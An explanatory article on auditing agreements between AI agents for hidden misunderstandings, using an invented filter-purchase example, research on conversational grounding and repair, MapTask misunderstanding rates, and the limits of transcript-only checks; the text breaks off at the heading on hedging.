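# Auditing agreements between AI agents for hidden misunderstandings

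## How two agents can agree in words and mean different deals

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it pursue a task in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as email or an ordering system, observes the outcome and plans the next step. Organisations already run such agents for their own work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect these agents to deal more and more with the agents of customers and suppliers.

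A *hidden mismatch* exists when two parties understand an agreement differently and nothing in their messages shows it. A *party* is an agent, or the person or firm it acts for, and its *reading* is what it believes the agreement commits each party to. Auditing for hidden mismatches means finding out whether the readings differ, ideally before anyone has shipped or paid for anything.

### The filter deal

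In an invented example, a buyer's agent writes to a supplier's agent in mid-February, "We need 400 units of the F7 filter. What is your price?" The supplier's agent answers, "We can supply 400 units. The F7 is 12.50 euros a unit." The buyer's agent responds, "We can order today at 12 euros a unit if you deliver by the end of the quarter." The supplier's agent checks its stock and replies, "Agreed at 12 euros. The end of the quarter is fine. That comes to 4,800 euros." The buyer's agent replies, "4,800 euros is within our budget. Please confirm the terms in one line." The supplier's agent closes the deal with the sixth message, "Confirmed: 400 units of the F7 filter at 12 euros a unit, delivered by the end of the quarter."

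Every turn answers the one before it, but the buyer's purchasing system lists the F7 by the box of ten, while the supplier's catalogue lists it by the single filter. The buyer's quarters also follow the calendar, whereas the supplier's financial year starts on 1 February, so the supplier's current quarter ends on 30 April.

| | Buyer's reading | Supplier's reading |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | a box of ten filters | one filter |
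| Goods | 4,000 filters | 400 filters |
| Price per filter | 1.20 euros | 12 euros |
| Total | 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros |
| Last day for delivery | 31 March | 30 April |

The two agents checked the total, but this could not expose any difference in what they meant by a unit. If a unit holds *k* filters, the order is for 400*k* filters at 12/*k* euros each. The *k* cancels, so the total is 4,800 euros for any *k*.

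On 1 April the buyer complains that the delivery is late, while the supplier believes it has most of the month left. The shipment then arrives with a tenth of the filters the buyer expected. Neither agent lied, and in the dispute both firms will quote the same sentence to argue that they kept their promises.

### Why every turn fits the last

Each agent interprets the messages they exchange through its *private context*, which is whatever it has that the other agent does not see. This can include instructions, documents, memory, tool results and unwritten assumptions.

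When the supplier's agent receives the request for 400 units, it looks up the F7 in a catalogue of single filters and quotes 12.50 euros. The buyer's agent compares the quote with the ceiling in its instructions, 13 euros a unit, and finds it reasonable. The agents also use different calendars for "the end of the quarter". The buyer's agent has 31 March on file, while the supplier's agent checks its stock up to 30 April and answers that the date is fine. Each reply correctly answers the message as the replying agent understood it, and it also seems correct to the recipient, which reads it in a different context.

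*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) connects this with a limit of classical communication theory. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory measures how much uncertainty about a message remains after the signal passes through a noisy channel, and it assumes that both ends know the rules for encoding and decoding. Between people, those rules are private and can diverge. The readings of the filter messages can differ tenfold even when every character arrives intact.

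A large gap can be easier to notice than a small one, because, as Abbaschian observes, it may produce stronger visible inconsistencies. In the filter deal, a box of ten at the wrong price happened to look like a normal purchase. If the buyer's unit had been a pallet of a thousand filters, its price ceiling would have been far higher, and a quote of 12.50 euros would probably have prompted a question.

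Current technology deliberately keeps each agent's context private. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could delegate work to one another, treats the other agent as opaque. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a client receives a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through. It does not receive the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An early version of Google's specification lists this opacity among the protocol's aims. Businesses have good reasons to want it, since no buyer wants to show a supplier its price ceiling, but it also hides the record that defines a unit as a box of ten.

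Running both agents on the same model probably would not do much to prevent such misunderstandings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a model can interpret the same ambiguous expression differently for different users, who keep using the same label and believe they are aligned. Its example is "equality", which a model might take as formal equality for one user and equality of opportunity for another. Similarly, if one copy of a model is given the buyer's item list and another the supplier's catalogue, the two will interpret "unit" differently.

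Replacing free text with a form prevents only some misunderstandings. A date field that accepts only calendar dates would have settled which quarter was meant, but a quantity field holding "400" would have left the unit ambiguous. Reid and colleagues make the point more generally: the agents in an exchange can attach different operational meanings to fields such as "deadline" or "authorised". They call this semantic divergence, and they call the resulting failure silent because each agent acts on its own interpretation.

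### Common ground, grounding and repair

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the study of human conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines *common ground* as participants' mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Participants add to it through *grounding*, the process of establishing that they have understood each other. Understanding is never perfect, so both sides need only come to believe that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for "current purposes".

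In Clark and Brennan's account, a contribution has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In their example, taken from a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Her query is a *repair*, a turn that signals or corrects a problem of understanding. They hold that the man had spoken an interrogative sentence but did not succeed in asking her the question until he had dealt with her query.

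They also hold that people look for positive evidence of understanding and do not settle for the absence of complaints. Continued attention counts, as does an acknowledgement such as "uh huh". A relevant next turn is usually excellent evidence, because somebody who gives a fitting answer has presumably understood the question.

The filter exchange is full of such evidence, including relevant next turns throughout, a worked sum, and a closing restatement. But this evidence has a serious weakness for an auditor, because the recipient of a reply judges whether it fits by what they themselves meant. The buyer's agent finds the supplier's replies fitting because it interprets them using the buyer's own item list. A verbatim restatement is even weaker evidence. Clark and Brennan distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it, and repeating the words proves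 only that they were heard correctly. That is enough when someone reads out a book number, as in another of their examples, where the only purpose is to get the characters right, but it is far from enough for an order of goods.

Participants in a conversation can therefore be wrong about what they share. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, adopt the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that a speaker's presuppositions are what the speaker *takes to be* common ground. Each participant has a separate set of presuppositions and assumes that the others presuppose the same things. In ordinary talk these sets differ only a little. They may differ more at the start when two firms have different catalogues and financial years, and nothing requires the firms' agents to compare them.

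People usually catch such misunderstandings because they so often initiate repair, stopping to clarify or correct what was said. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which speakers did this about once every 1.4 minutes. Asking "is a unit one filter or a box?" would have ended the filter mismatch in the second turn. But something has to prompt a repair, and neither agent encountered anything odd.

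### The formal definition

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, put the idea into symbols. They study dialogues that end in apparent agreement while the participants still differ over goals, assumptions or plans. Each participant $i$ brings three things to the dialogue:

- a public profile $r_i$, such as a role and declared expertise, which the others can observe;
- a private agenda $g_i$, the goals and priorities that $i$ pursues without stating them;
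- tacit assumptions $a_i$, the premises that $i$ considers too settled to be worth saying.

Write $\tau$ for the dialogue and $u(\tau)$ for its *transcript*, the messages that passed between the parties. Let $I$ be the set of issues on which the dialogue commits somebody to something. The reading of participant $i$ on an issue $x$ is then

$$c_i(x) = C(x;\, r_i, g_i, a_i, u(\tau)),$$

where $C$ stands for the process of interpretation. The transcript enters everyone's reading in the same form, so the differences come from the other terms. The hidden mismatches are the issues on which at least two readings differ, given that the dialogue ended in apparent agreement:

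$$M(\tau) = \{\, x \in I : c_i(x) \neq c_j(x) \text{ for some } i \neq j \,\}.$$

For the filter deal, let the issues be the type of filter, the number of filters, the price of each filter, the total, and the last day for delivery. The buyer reads the deal as 4,000 filters at 1.20 euros each, delivered by 31 March, while the supplier reads it as 400 filters at 12 euros each, delivered by 30 April. $M(\tau)$ therefore contains the number, the price, and the delivery date. It excludes the type and the total because both agents read them the same way.

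The wording of the issues matters a great deal. If the list had used "number of units", both readings would have been 400 and the set would have lost its most expensive member. An issue has to describe something in the world, such as how many filters come off the lorry, rather than repeat the term that may be causing the misunderstanding.

The definition treats the parties as equals, which suits a deal. By contrast, Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between what a speaker meant and what a listener reconstructed, making the speaker's meaning the standard. The supplier's agent wrote the final line of the filter deal, but the wording grew out of both sides' messages and both firms stand behind it, so neither side's reading is the standard for judging the other's. The equal-party definition doesn't settle who should win the dispute.

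Abbaschian's definition is more useful in another respect, because it sets a threshold for which differences matter. Liu and colleagues count any difference, however trivial, while Abbaschian calls a divergence material when it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. If the buyer pictures brown cartons and the supplier packs in white ones, their readings differ, but the difference doesn't matter to either of them. An auditor will want to use both the symmetrical comparison and the threshold.

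Wording can be ambiguous without causing a mismatch, which occurs only when the two parties read it differently. If two firms both use "unit" to mean a single filter, the word is still ambiguous, but their deal goes through without trouble.

### Kinds of mismatch

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) groups differing interpretations of "the task, question, terms, or answer target" into one class of failure. Liu and colleagues divide hidden mismatches into six kinds.

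Two of the six mismatches concern what a word means or refers to. In a *definitional* mismatch, one term has two meanings. For example, a technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it". The lead means an old codebase written in the programming language Lua, but the engineer spends the week on PyTorch, Torch's modern namesake. The word "unit" in the filter deal is another example. In a *referential* mismatch, the parties agree on the kind of thing but have different ones in mind, as with "the quarter". *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) describes a case from a corpus of recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route and neither can see the other's map. The guide's map shows two parked vans, but the follower's shows only one. The guide tells the follower to go to the parked van, and the follower acknowledges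 the instruction but heads for the wrong one. The guide then notices the mistake and corrects it.

In a *criterial* mismatch, the parties have different standards for success. In one of Liu and colleagues' synthetic dialogues, a head of research and a head of product strategy at an asset manager agree that a forecasting model shows "clear economic gains". The researcher means strong gross profits in a test on past data, while the strategist means gains that remain after trading costs and market impact at the scale of a large institution.

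In a *scopal* mismatch, the parties have different ideas of where a task stops. The buyer might take "delivered" to include carrying the filters up to the plant room, while the supplier's driver stops at the loading bay. In a *presuppositional* mismatch, one party takes for granted a fact or an earlier decision that the other does not share. For example, the buyer's agent might assume that the 60-day payment terms of last year's contract still apply, while the supplier's agent has no record of that contract. In a *procedural* mismatch, the parties share a goal but have different methods in mind. In another synthetic dialogue, about software that flags possible insider trading, a product manager and a data scientist agree to "refresh the graph" of linked trades. The manager means rerunning the existing process on recent data, but the data scientist intends to change how the software builds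 the graph.

Hidden mismatches mostly arise from something other than words with two senses. Of the 116 mismatches that participants in 18 real working meetings confirmed, Liu and colleagues classed 31.9% as criterial, 20.7% as procedural, 18.1% as definitional, 16.4% as scopal, 7.8% as presuppositional and 2.6% as referential. A glossary of terms would not have resolved most of these. The 116 include repeats, since three question-writing models sometimes found the same mismatch. The participants also already worked together, and firms with separate calendars and item codes may well have more referential mismatches than close colleagues do.

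### Two ways of checking

An auditor can look for a mismatch in two ways. A *transcript-level check* uses only the messages exchanged. On the filter deal, it can confirm the arithmetic, find contradictions, and show that nobody defined "unit" or "quarter", but it cannot show whether the two firms understand either term differently. A *cross-party check* obtains each party's reading separately and compares them. If the auditor asks each side how many individual filters it expects to change hands and by what date, one answers 4,000 by 31 March and the other 400 by 30 April. Liu and colleagues built their experiments on questions of this type. The auditor can also get each reading from the *log*, which is the transcript plus whatever private context, reasoning, tool calls and actions somebody kept. This requires both firms to cooperate because, as Reid and colleagues point out, each organisation's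 logs stay within that organisation and are not combined by default.

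## Where hidden mismatches arise and how often

A cross-party check takes effort from both firms, so an auditor will rarely run one on every term of every deal. Knowing where two readings are most likely to differ helps the auditor choose which terms to check. The most detailed evidence comes from conversations in which people describe maps to each other, because researchers have worked out what both speakers had in mind.

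### The Map Task

The mix-up over the parked van comes from the HCRC MapTask, a corpus of 128 recorded conversations that Anne Anderson and colleagues described in 1991. The guide, called the giver, has a map with a route on it, and the follower must draw that route on another map of the same area. There are 16 pairs of maps, each used in eight conversations.

The two maps differ on purpose. Li and colleagues count 267 landmark names, of which 132 label the same thing in the same place on both maps. Another 99 appear on only one map. Twenty names belong to ten landmarks that have a different label on each map, such as "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs". The other 16, including the parked van, appear twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's. These can mislead the follower, because the van on both maps is farther from the route than the van on only the giver's map.

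### Recording two referents for each expression

Annotators usually give each expression in a conversation a single referent, which presupposes that speaker and listener agree. Li and colleagues recorded two: the landmark the speaker intended and the landmark the listener understood. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, label 13,077 expressions from the transcripts and a list of the landmarks on both maps. For each expression the model first named the speaker's landmark and then answered five questions in order:

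1. Does the expression only ask or deny that a landmark exists, as in "Do you have a parked van?"
2. Does the listener respond to it at all?
3. Does the listener take it in without asking for a repetition or an explanation?
4. Does the listener link it to a particular landmark?
5. Is that landmark missing from the listener's own map, so that the listener has to imagine where it is?

A yes to question 1, or a no to any of questions 2 to 4, leaves the expression *pending*, meaning the two people have not yet settled what it refers to. Otherwise, the model identifies the listener's landmark. The expression is *aligned* if that landmark matches the speaker's and *misunderstood* if it doesn't.

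The parked van passes all five questions. The giver doesn't ask in the instruction whether a van exists, and the follower links the van mentioned to a particular one on the follower's own map. Only the last comparison reveals the mismatch, because the giver means the upper van and the follower has found the lower one.

### What the rates show

Of the 13,077 expressions, 72.1% were aligned, 26.0% were pending and 1.8% were misunderstood. The last figure depends on whether two labels for one landmark are counted as one landmark or two. When Li and colleagues counted them as two, 924 expressions (7.1%) were classed as misunderstood. They then merged the ten pairs of labels, reasoning that people who say "old mill" and "mill wheel" usually soon agree that they mean the same place, and the count fell to 239.

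The average conceals large differences between landmarks:

| Landmark | Expressions | Misunderstood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same on both maps | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Different name on each map | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

Duplicated landmarks account for 7.3% of the expressions but nearly half of the misunderstandings. The maps were designed to cause misunderstandings, so the 12.0% figure is not a natural base rate, and the ordering is more useful to an auditor than the numbers.

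A second van on the giver's map does more damage than a van missing from the follower's, because the follower is less likely to notice the mismatch. A follower who has no van looks for it, finds nothing and usually says so, which puts the problem in the transcript. In *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026), 63% of expressions for landmarks on only one map were pending. A follower with one van finds a van that fits the instruction, even if the giver means the other one. The giver can see both vans but already knows which one the instruction is about, so neither of them has a reason to ask or explain which van is meant.

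Even a clarification request may fail to prevent a misunderstanding. In one conversation, the giver mentions a meadow and the follower asks, "a vast meadow?" The giver answers, "a vast meadow". The giver's map has two vast meadows, and the giver means the lower one, but the follower's map has only the upper one. The answer just repeats the ambiguous name, so the question creates a misunderstanding. The two settle on the upper meadow only after the follower adds a location, "just below the blacksmiths and carpenters".

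The misunderstanding rate also varies with who uses the expression. For duplicated landmarks, Zhu and colleagues found a rate of 13.9% when the giver used it and 8.4% when the follower did. Only the giver has two candidates, and can easily forget that the name fits both.

### Agreement that does not last

Some time after the speakers in the meadow conversation settle on the upper meadow, the giver says "a vast meadow" again but means the lower one. The follower can't locate it.

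Zhu and colleagues looked for this pattern across the corpus by tracing reference chains, each consisting of all the mentions of one landmark in one conversation. Of the 108 chains for duplicated landmarks, 38.9% reached alignment and later lost it, compared with 9.9% of the chains for identical landmarks. Chain length cannot explain the gap. Longer chains have more chances to go wrong, but the chains for identical landmarks were longer on average (8.2 mentions against 7.0).

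Falling out of alignment includes going back to pending, which can happen when somebody merely asks about the landmark again, so the 38.9% isn't a misunderstanding rate. A closer measure is the share of chains with at least one misunderstood expression, which was 37.0% for duplicated landmarks and 0.9% for identical ones.

The people in these conversations were quite good at repairing misunderstandings. Zhu and colleagues searched for silent switches, where somebody moved to a different landmark with no question or check within three utterances. They found 15, or 0.2% of the aligned expressions. They conclude that the original repairs worked and that later mentions reopened the ambiguity. For an auditor, this means that a clear definition early in a transcript doesn't settle what the same word means forty messages later, because the other thing it could refer to, such as the second van on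 the map, is still there.

### How far to trust the labels

GPT-5 produced nearly all of these labels. One of the researchers checked every label in three of the 128 conversations and found at least one error in 28 of the 504 expressions (5.6%). If that rate held throughout the corpus, about 730 expressions would have a labelling error, three times the number labelled misunderstood. Many of these errors would not change the final category, or would only move an expression between pending and aligned, but the 1.8% rate of misunderstanding could still be inaccurate. Labelling errors are a much less likely explanation for the difference between 0.2% and 12.0%, although GPT-5 had information about which landmarks were duplicated, which may have biased its labels towards misunderstanding for those landmarks.

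The labels may also miss silent cases. In one conversation the giver mistook the finish for the start, and the two people were at odds for nearly half of it. GPT-5 did not catch this from the beginning. Li and colleagues partly blame what they call omniscient bias, in which an annotator who can see both maps overestimates how much each person knows and treats contradictions as noise. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, found a related bias in a vision-language model, which became more inclined to judge that two people agreed once it could see their maps. An auditor who compares two firms' records side by side risks the same bias. The labels also cover only landmarks, so they leave out disagreements about direction or distance.

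One or both people may notice a mismatch of landmarks. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) added two items to each record: what the speaker believes the listener understood, and what the listener believes the speaker meant. These items separate mismatches that neither person has noticed from those that at least one has. GPT-5 inferred these beliefs as well, and in a blind check of 60 items it agreed with a human annotation about four times in five. The paper's misunderstanding rates, 5.5% and 9.1%, are not directly comparable with the 1.8% rate because they have a different denominator. The test set behind the 9.1% rate consists of 692 pending and 69 misunderstood expressions, with no aligned ones.

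### A second corpus, and a figure to avoid

In OneCommon, two people each see seven dots of varying size and shade. Four to six of the dots appear in both views, and the pair must agree on one of these by text chat. Each then chooses one dot. In one example, the players agree, "let's choose the larger one," and then make their selections.

Zhu and colleagues compare a 56% selection failure rate for OneCommon with 1.8% for MapTask, but they don't explain how they derived the 56%, and it conflicts with the corpus's own figures. *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) reports that 5,191 of the 6,760 conversations succeeded, so the failure rate to use is 23.2%.

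Neither number can be compared with 1.8%, because OneCommon's rate is per conversation and MapTask's is per expression. The average MapTask conversation contains about 102 labelled expressions, nearly two of them misunderstood, so its rate per conversation would be much higher. A wrong choice of dot also might not come from a misunderstanding, since two players who know they haven't found a common dot may guess. Udagawa and Aizawa labelled referents only in the successful conversations and only from the speaker's view, so nobody can calculate a two-sided rate from those labels.

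In OneCommon, pairs failed more often when their private views overlapped less. The paper that introduced it, *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (2019), reports that pairs failed 13% of the time with six dots in common, 23% with five, and 34% with four.

Zhu and colleagues also found that neither the frequency of questions nor the amount of hedging predicted success, and that the failed conversations were longer and contained more hedging. These results cast doubt on the assumption that a conversation full of questions and careful qualifications is safer than a brisk one. It probably matters more whether a question separates the candidates, as "just below the blacksmiths" did and "a vast meadow?" did not.

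### Between language-model agents

The closest experiments on agents measure whether a pair completes a task but do not record what each agent took a term to mean, so there is still no rate for agents comparable to MapTask's.

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between pairs of agents using GPT-4o, a now old OpenAI model. One of the four puzzles was a version of the Map Task in which one agent sees the map and the other moves. The pairs reached the destination in 55 of 100 attempts. The other 45 can't be assumed to be hidden mismatches, because an agent can misread the map or repeat a failed move even when both agents understand every word the same way.

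Some individual cases are clear, however. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on mazes, giving each of two agents a map with about half the cells hidden. In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, a model from xAI, the first agent gave coordinates as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5). Swapping the two numbers leaves both points unchanged, so agreeing on them could not expose the difference. Agreeing on the total in the filter deal could not expose the mismatch either, because 4,800 euros is correct under either meaning of "unit".

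Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, compared how 11 models did alone and in pairs on 32 puzzles. For every model, pairing hurt performance most on spatial puzzles, where the agents must align their frames of reference. This fits the idea that unstated conventions are dangerous, but spatial puzzles are also less forgiving because one wrong step ruins the rest of a path. In one run, an agent listed the walls on its own map with rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected some coordinates in the next message but never challenged the list, and the false walls shaped the route they agreed on. A correction in a transcript may therefore leave earlier statements based on the same mistake uncorrected.

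*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), by contrast, found almost no systematic miscommunication between two copies of one model playing a guessing game. The pair lost games because one agent or the other made an ordinary mistake. Such mistakes occurred in only 2–3% of rounds, but the pair lost about 25% of games in which all ten rounds had to go right.

The same arithmetic applies to contracts. If each of *n* terms has an independent chance *p* of a mismatch, the chance that a deal contains at least one is

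$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each term independently has a 2% chance of a hidden mismatch, the chance of at least one mismatch is 18% for an agreement with ten terms and 45% for one with thirty. Real terms are not independent, since one bad definition can affect several clauses, but a long agreement can still carry a substantial risk even when the rate per term is low.

### What to examine first

An auditor with many exchanges to choose from should start with long agreements, parties whose records have little in common, and first deals between firms. Within an exchange, the evidence suggests checking for signs of a mismatch in roughly the following order. MapTask provides rates for some of these signs, and the others are placed by judgement.

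1. A word fits more than one thing in a party's records. In the filter deal, "the end of the quarter" qualifies, because the supplier presumably knows calendar quarters as well as its own financial ones. The auditor could find this from the supplier's side alone. "Unit" is nastier: each firm has only one meaning on file, and the two meanings differ. MapTask contains no landmark of that sort and so gives no rate for it, but neither agent had a second candidate to make it hesitate.

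2. A number or date depends on a convention that nobody stated, and the parties' only check comes out the same under either convention. The total of 4,800 euros is such a check.

3. A term returns after the parties have settled it. Suppose the buyer's agent had asked about boxes in February and received a clear answer. A repeat order in May for "another 400 units" could reopen the question, especially if the new agent has no record of the old conversation.

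4. Only one party has the thing on record. If the buyer's agent assumes last year's payment terms and the supplier has no trace of them, any mention of those terms will probably prompt a question. The danger is greater when nobody mentions them, as in the filter deal.

5. Two names resemble each other. MapTask's participants confused "white mountain" with "slate mountain", and "rock fall" with "stones". The auditor should check whether the supplier sells anything else with a name close to F7.

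6. The parties use different names for one thing, such as the buyer's stock number and the supplier's catalogue number. Both sides can see that the names differ, and the rate in MapTask was only 1.4%.

7. Both parties' records contain the same entry under the same name. If the F7 is the same model of filter in both systems, it can wait until last.

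## What a check of the transcript alone can find

An auditor usually starts with the messages, because one party can hand them over without asking the other for anything. Some mismatches do leave traces there, and software can search thousands of exchanges for them cheaply. An auditor can also ask a *judge model*, a language model that took no part in the exchange, for an overall verdict. On the six messages of the filter deal, these checks would turn up very little:

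| Check | Result on the filter deal |
|---|---|
| Contradictions | None: 400 × 12 = 4,800, and the quantity never changes |
| Unanswered questions | None: the price question and the request for confirmation both get a direct reply |
| Changes in a term's use | None: both agents write of 400 units and a price per unit throughout |
| Missing acknowledgements | One: the buyer's agent does not reply to the final confirmation |
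| Repair | None |
| Hedging | None |
| Shared wording | High: the supplier's closing line reuses the buyer's terms |
| Judge model's verdict | Probably that the parties agreed |

The one flag is useless because a "thank you" from the buyer's agent would have cleared it, and the buyer would still have expected 4,000 filters.

### Contradictions and unanswered questions

A check for contradictions compares statements about the same thing. It exposes a mismatch when the parties have said enough about what a term implies for their readings to conflict. If the supplier's agent had added that the goods would leave the warehouse on 20 April, a reader who assumed calendar quarters would have noticed a conflict with "the end of the quarter". But neither agent mentioned a date, a number of boxes or the size of the shipment.

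An auditor can also find a contradiction but mistake its cause. In *Repair after Next Turn*, the sociologist Schegloff (1992) analyses a call to an American radio phone-in from the late 1960s. The host and the caller were comparing a withdrawal from Vietnam with the Korean War, and both kept saying "there". The caller insisted that American troops were there under the United Nations. The host answered that the UN had never taken any action and told the caller to check the facts. They discovered that the caller had meant Korea and the host Vietnam only when the caller phoned back later in the programme to cite the World Almanac.

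Software searching the first call would easily find the contradiction, but the contradiction would look like a dispute about history. When two firms contradict each other, an auditor should ask whether they mean the same thing by their words before asking which is right.

Unanswered questions are easier to find and often worth following up. If the buyer's agent had asked how the filters were packed and the supplier's agent had replied only about the price, the transcript would have shown a gap at the point they misunderstood. An answered question may still have been misunderstood. Software that pairs questions with replies can check whether a reply of the right kind followed, but not whether the question got across in Clark and Brennan's sense. For example, "12.50 euros a unit" is the right kind of reply whether the question was about a box or a single filter.

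### Changes in a term's use and missing acknowledgements

An auditor can follow a term through a transcript by collecting every use of it and comparing the quantities, prices, dates and descriptions around it. This catches a "unit" that costs 12 euros in one message and 120 in another, or an early definition that later messages ignore. But because it compares uses of a word over time, it can miss a mismatch between two parties who each use the word consistently, as both agents in the filter deal did. It can also miss a change in meaning when the wording stays the same, as when "a vast meadow" came to mean a different meadow in the Map Task.

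Changes in wording also cause false alarms, because people who discuss the same things repeatedly tend to shorten what they call them. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations recorded in 2001 in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of baskets and dogs over repeated rounds. The number of words fell by about half by the second round, yet every pair matched every picture correctly. An auditor who flagged each dropped word would have mistaken the students' growing efficiency for misunderstanding.

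Acknowledgements show that a message arrived and that the recipient was willing to go on. A missing acknowledgement is worth checking when it follows a new condition, since a condition that nobody accepted may not be part of the deal. But even when a recipient acknowledges a message, they may have accepted something other than what the sender meant. In one of Schegloff's transcripts, a civil defence director calls the home of Phil, who manages the municipal truck yard. The director says "Phil!" and hears a yes, then gives his own name and hears another yes. The person on the line says "Oh you want my daddy" only after the director asks about requests for trucks. The manager's son was also named Phil, so both acknowledgements were truthful.

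### Repair and the next turn

A repair, such as "do you mean boxes?", shows an auditor that a misunderstanding occurred or nearly occurred, and which words caused it. A transcript with no repair is harder to interpret. Schegloff makes the best case for treating the absence of repair as a sign that people understood each other.

In his account, each turn shows how its speaker understood the previous turn. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" has treated the other person's words as a finished turn and as a question about their state. The first speaker can compare that understanding with what they meant, and correct it if it is wrong. For example, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. The engineer started pointing out shelters, and the press officer explained that the question was about roads.

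If the first speaker doesn't notice a misunderstanding, the other person can still catch it as the conversation continues. A visiting researcher asked a receptionist, "do you have a calendar", and the receptionist said yes and reached for the one on the desk. When the researcher then asked for one that hangs on the wall, the receptionist realised that the researcher wanted a calendar to keep, and said, "Oh, you want one."

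Schegloff calls these corrections the last defence of mutual understanding that the structure of conversation provides. After them, people discover a misunderstanding only if the subject matters again. He argues that if no one repairs an utterance at any of these opportunities, an observer may treat the understanding shown in the replies as one the parties have effectively ratified. If so, an auditor could tell from the replies what the parties understood.

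But Schegloff adds that "the absence of repair is not a guarantee" of an acceptable understanding. Sometimes the speaker notices a misunderstanding but lets it pass. In one phone call, a woman asked whether her sister's husband had gone golfing, and the sister answered as though the question were about herself. The woman sympathised, and a moment later asked about the husband as if for the first time. In other cases, such as the radio call, the speaker doesn't notice the misunderstanding.

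This defence misses hidden mismatches because it works only when a reply looks wrong to the person who receives it. The receptionist's "yes" fitted both a request to borrow a calendar and a request to keep one, so neither person noticed the mismatch until the researcher asked for more. In the filter deal, everything the agents say before closing fits both readings, and the delivery is the first event that fits only one.

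### Failing to notice nonsense

Repair also requires people to notice replies that make no sense under any reading, and they are surprisingly bad at this. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, tested this by secretly crossing two conversations. Two pairs of students chatted by instant message at the same time for 15 minutes. Each pair discussed a cartoon of five famous people, and no one appeared in both cartoons. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software connected each student to someone from the other pair while still labelling every incoming message "Partner". Afterwards the students were asked whether they had been in a group with crossed conversations, and a correct answer earned three dollars.

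In one version, the students looked for colour differences between their two copies of the cartoon. In the other, they discussed which of the people they would most and least like to spend a day with. The researchers set aside students whose answers contradicted each other, which left 34 of the original 40:

| Task | Noticed the crossings |
|---|---|
| Finding colour differences | 11 of 19 (58%) |
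| Choosing people to spend a day with | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Both | 21 of 34 (62%) |

Even these rates probably overstate how many people noticed. In uncrossed control chats, 6 of 20 students also said that somebody had crossed their conversation, so some of those who "noticed" were presumably guessing. Before the experiment, the researchers described a similar situation to 20 students and professors, who all expected the person on the receiving end to notice.

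A crossing might happen to bring in a message that fits, so Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, replaced one message from each student with a fake that could not fit. In one study, the fake praised a celebrity who was not among the six in the picture, for example "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me". In the other, the celebrity was in the picture but the supposed sender was the wrong sex, so a man seemed to write "women like me" to somebody who had just met him. The students then tried to find the fake in a transcript, which helped the researchers exclude guessers. Of the remaining students, 57% noticed the fake in the first study and 67% in the second. Across both studies, 26 of 68 (38%) did not notice it.

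People can also miss nonsense when they talk face to face. In *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech*, Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016) had an accomplice say "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" during a conversation about silly hypothetical choices. Of 30 participants, 20 thought they had heard no nonsense sentence. Only one of the other ten could pick it out of a list a few minutes later.

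These results put a limit on how much a lack of repair should reassure an auditor. By Bayes' rule, it raises the odds that the parties share a reading by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{no repair} \mid \text{same reading})}{P(\text{no repair} \mid \text{different readings})}.$$

The top of this fraction is at most 1. People don't repair problems they haven't noticed, so if 38% miss even a blatant one, the bottom is at least 0.38 and the fraction is at most about 2.6. An auditor who gave a term a 10% chance of a mismatch could therefore lower that estimate to about 4% at best after seeing no repair. A hidden mismatch is much harder to notice than a message about Oprah, which brings the fraction closer to 1, the value at which a lack of repair is no evidence.

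The 38% comes from students chatting with little at stake, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that the students may have cared more about a pleasant conversation than an accurate one. Agents placing an order may behave differently, and none of these experiments tested software agents. But a more attentive agent would not have helped in the filter deal, because every message made sense.

An outside reader does have an advantage at spotting exchanges that make no sense. Galantucci and Roberts gave transcripts to four judges who had not taken part and asked them to pick out the crossed conversations. The judges missed only 1 of 20 in the colour task and 4 of 20 in the other task. They knew what to look for, had no time limit and could double their reward with a perfect score. An auditor in the same position can expect to catch an agent that has answered the wrong thread or lost a message.

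### Hedging and shared wording

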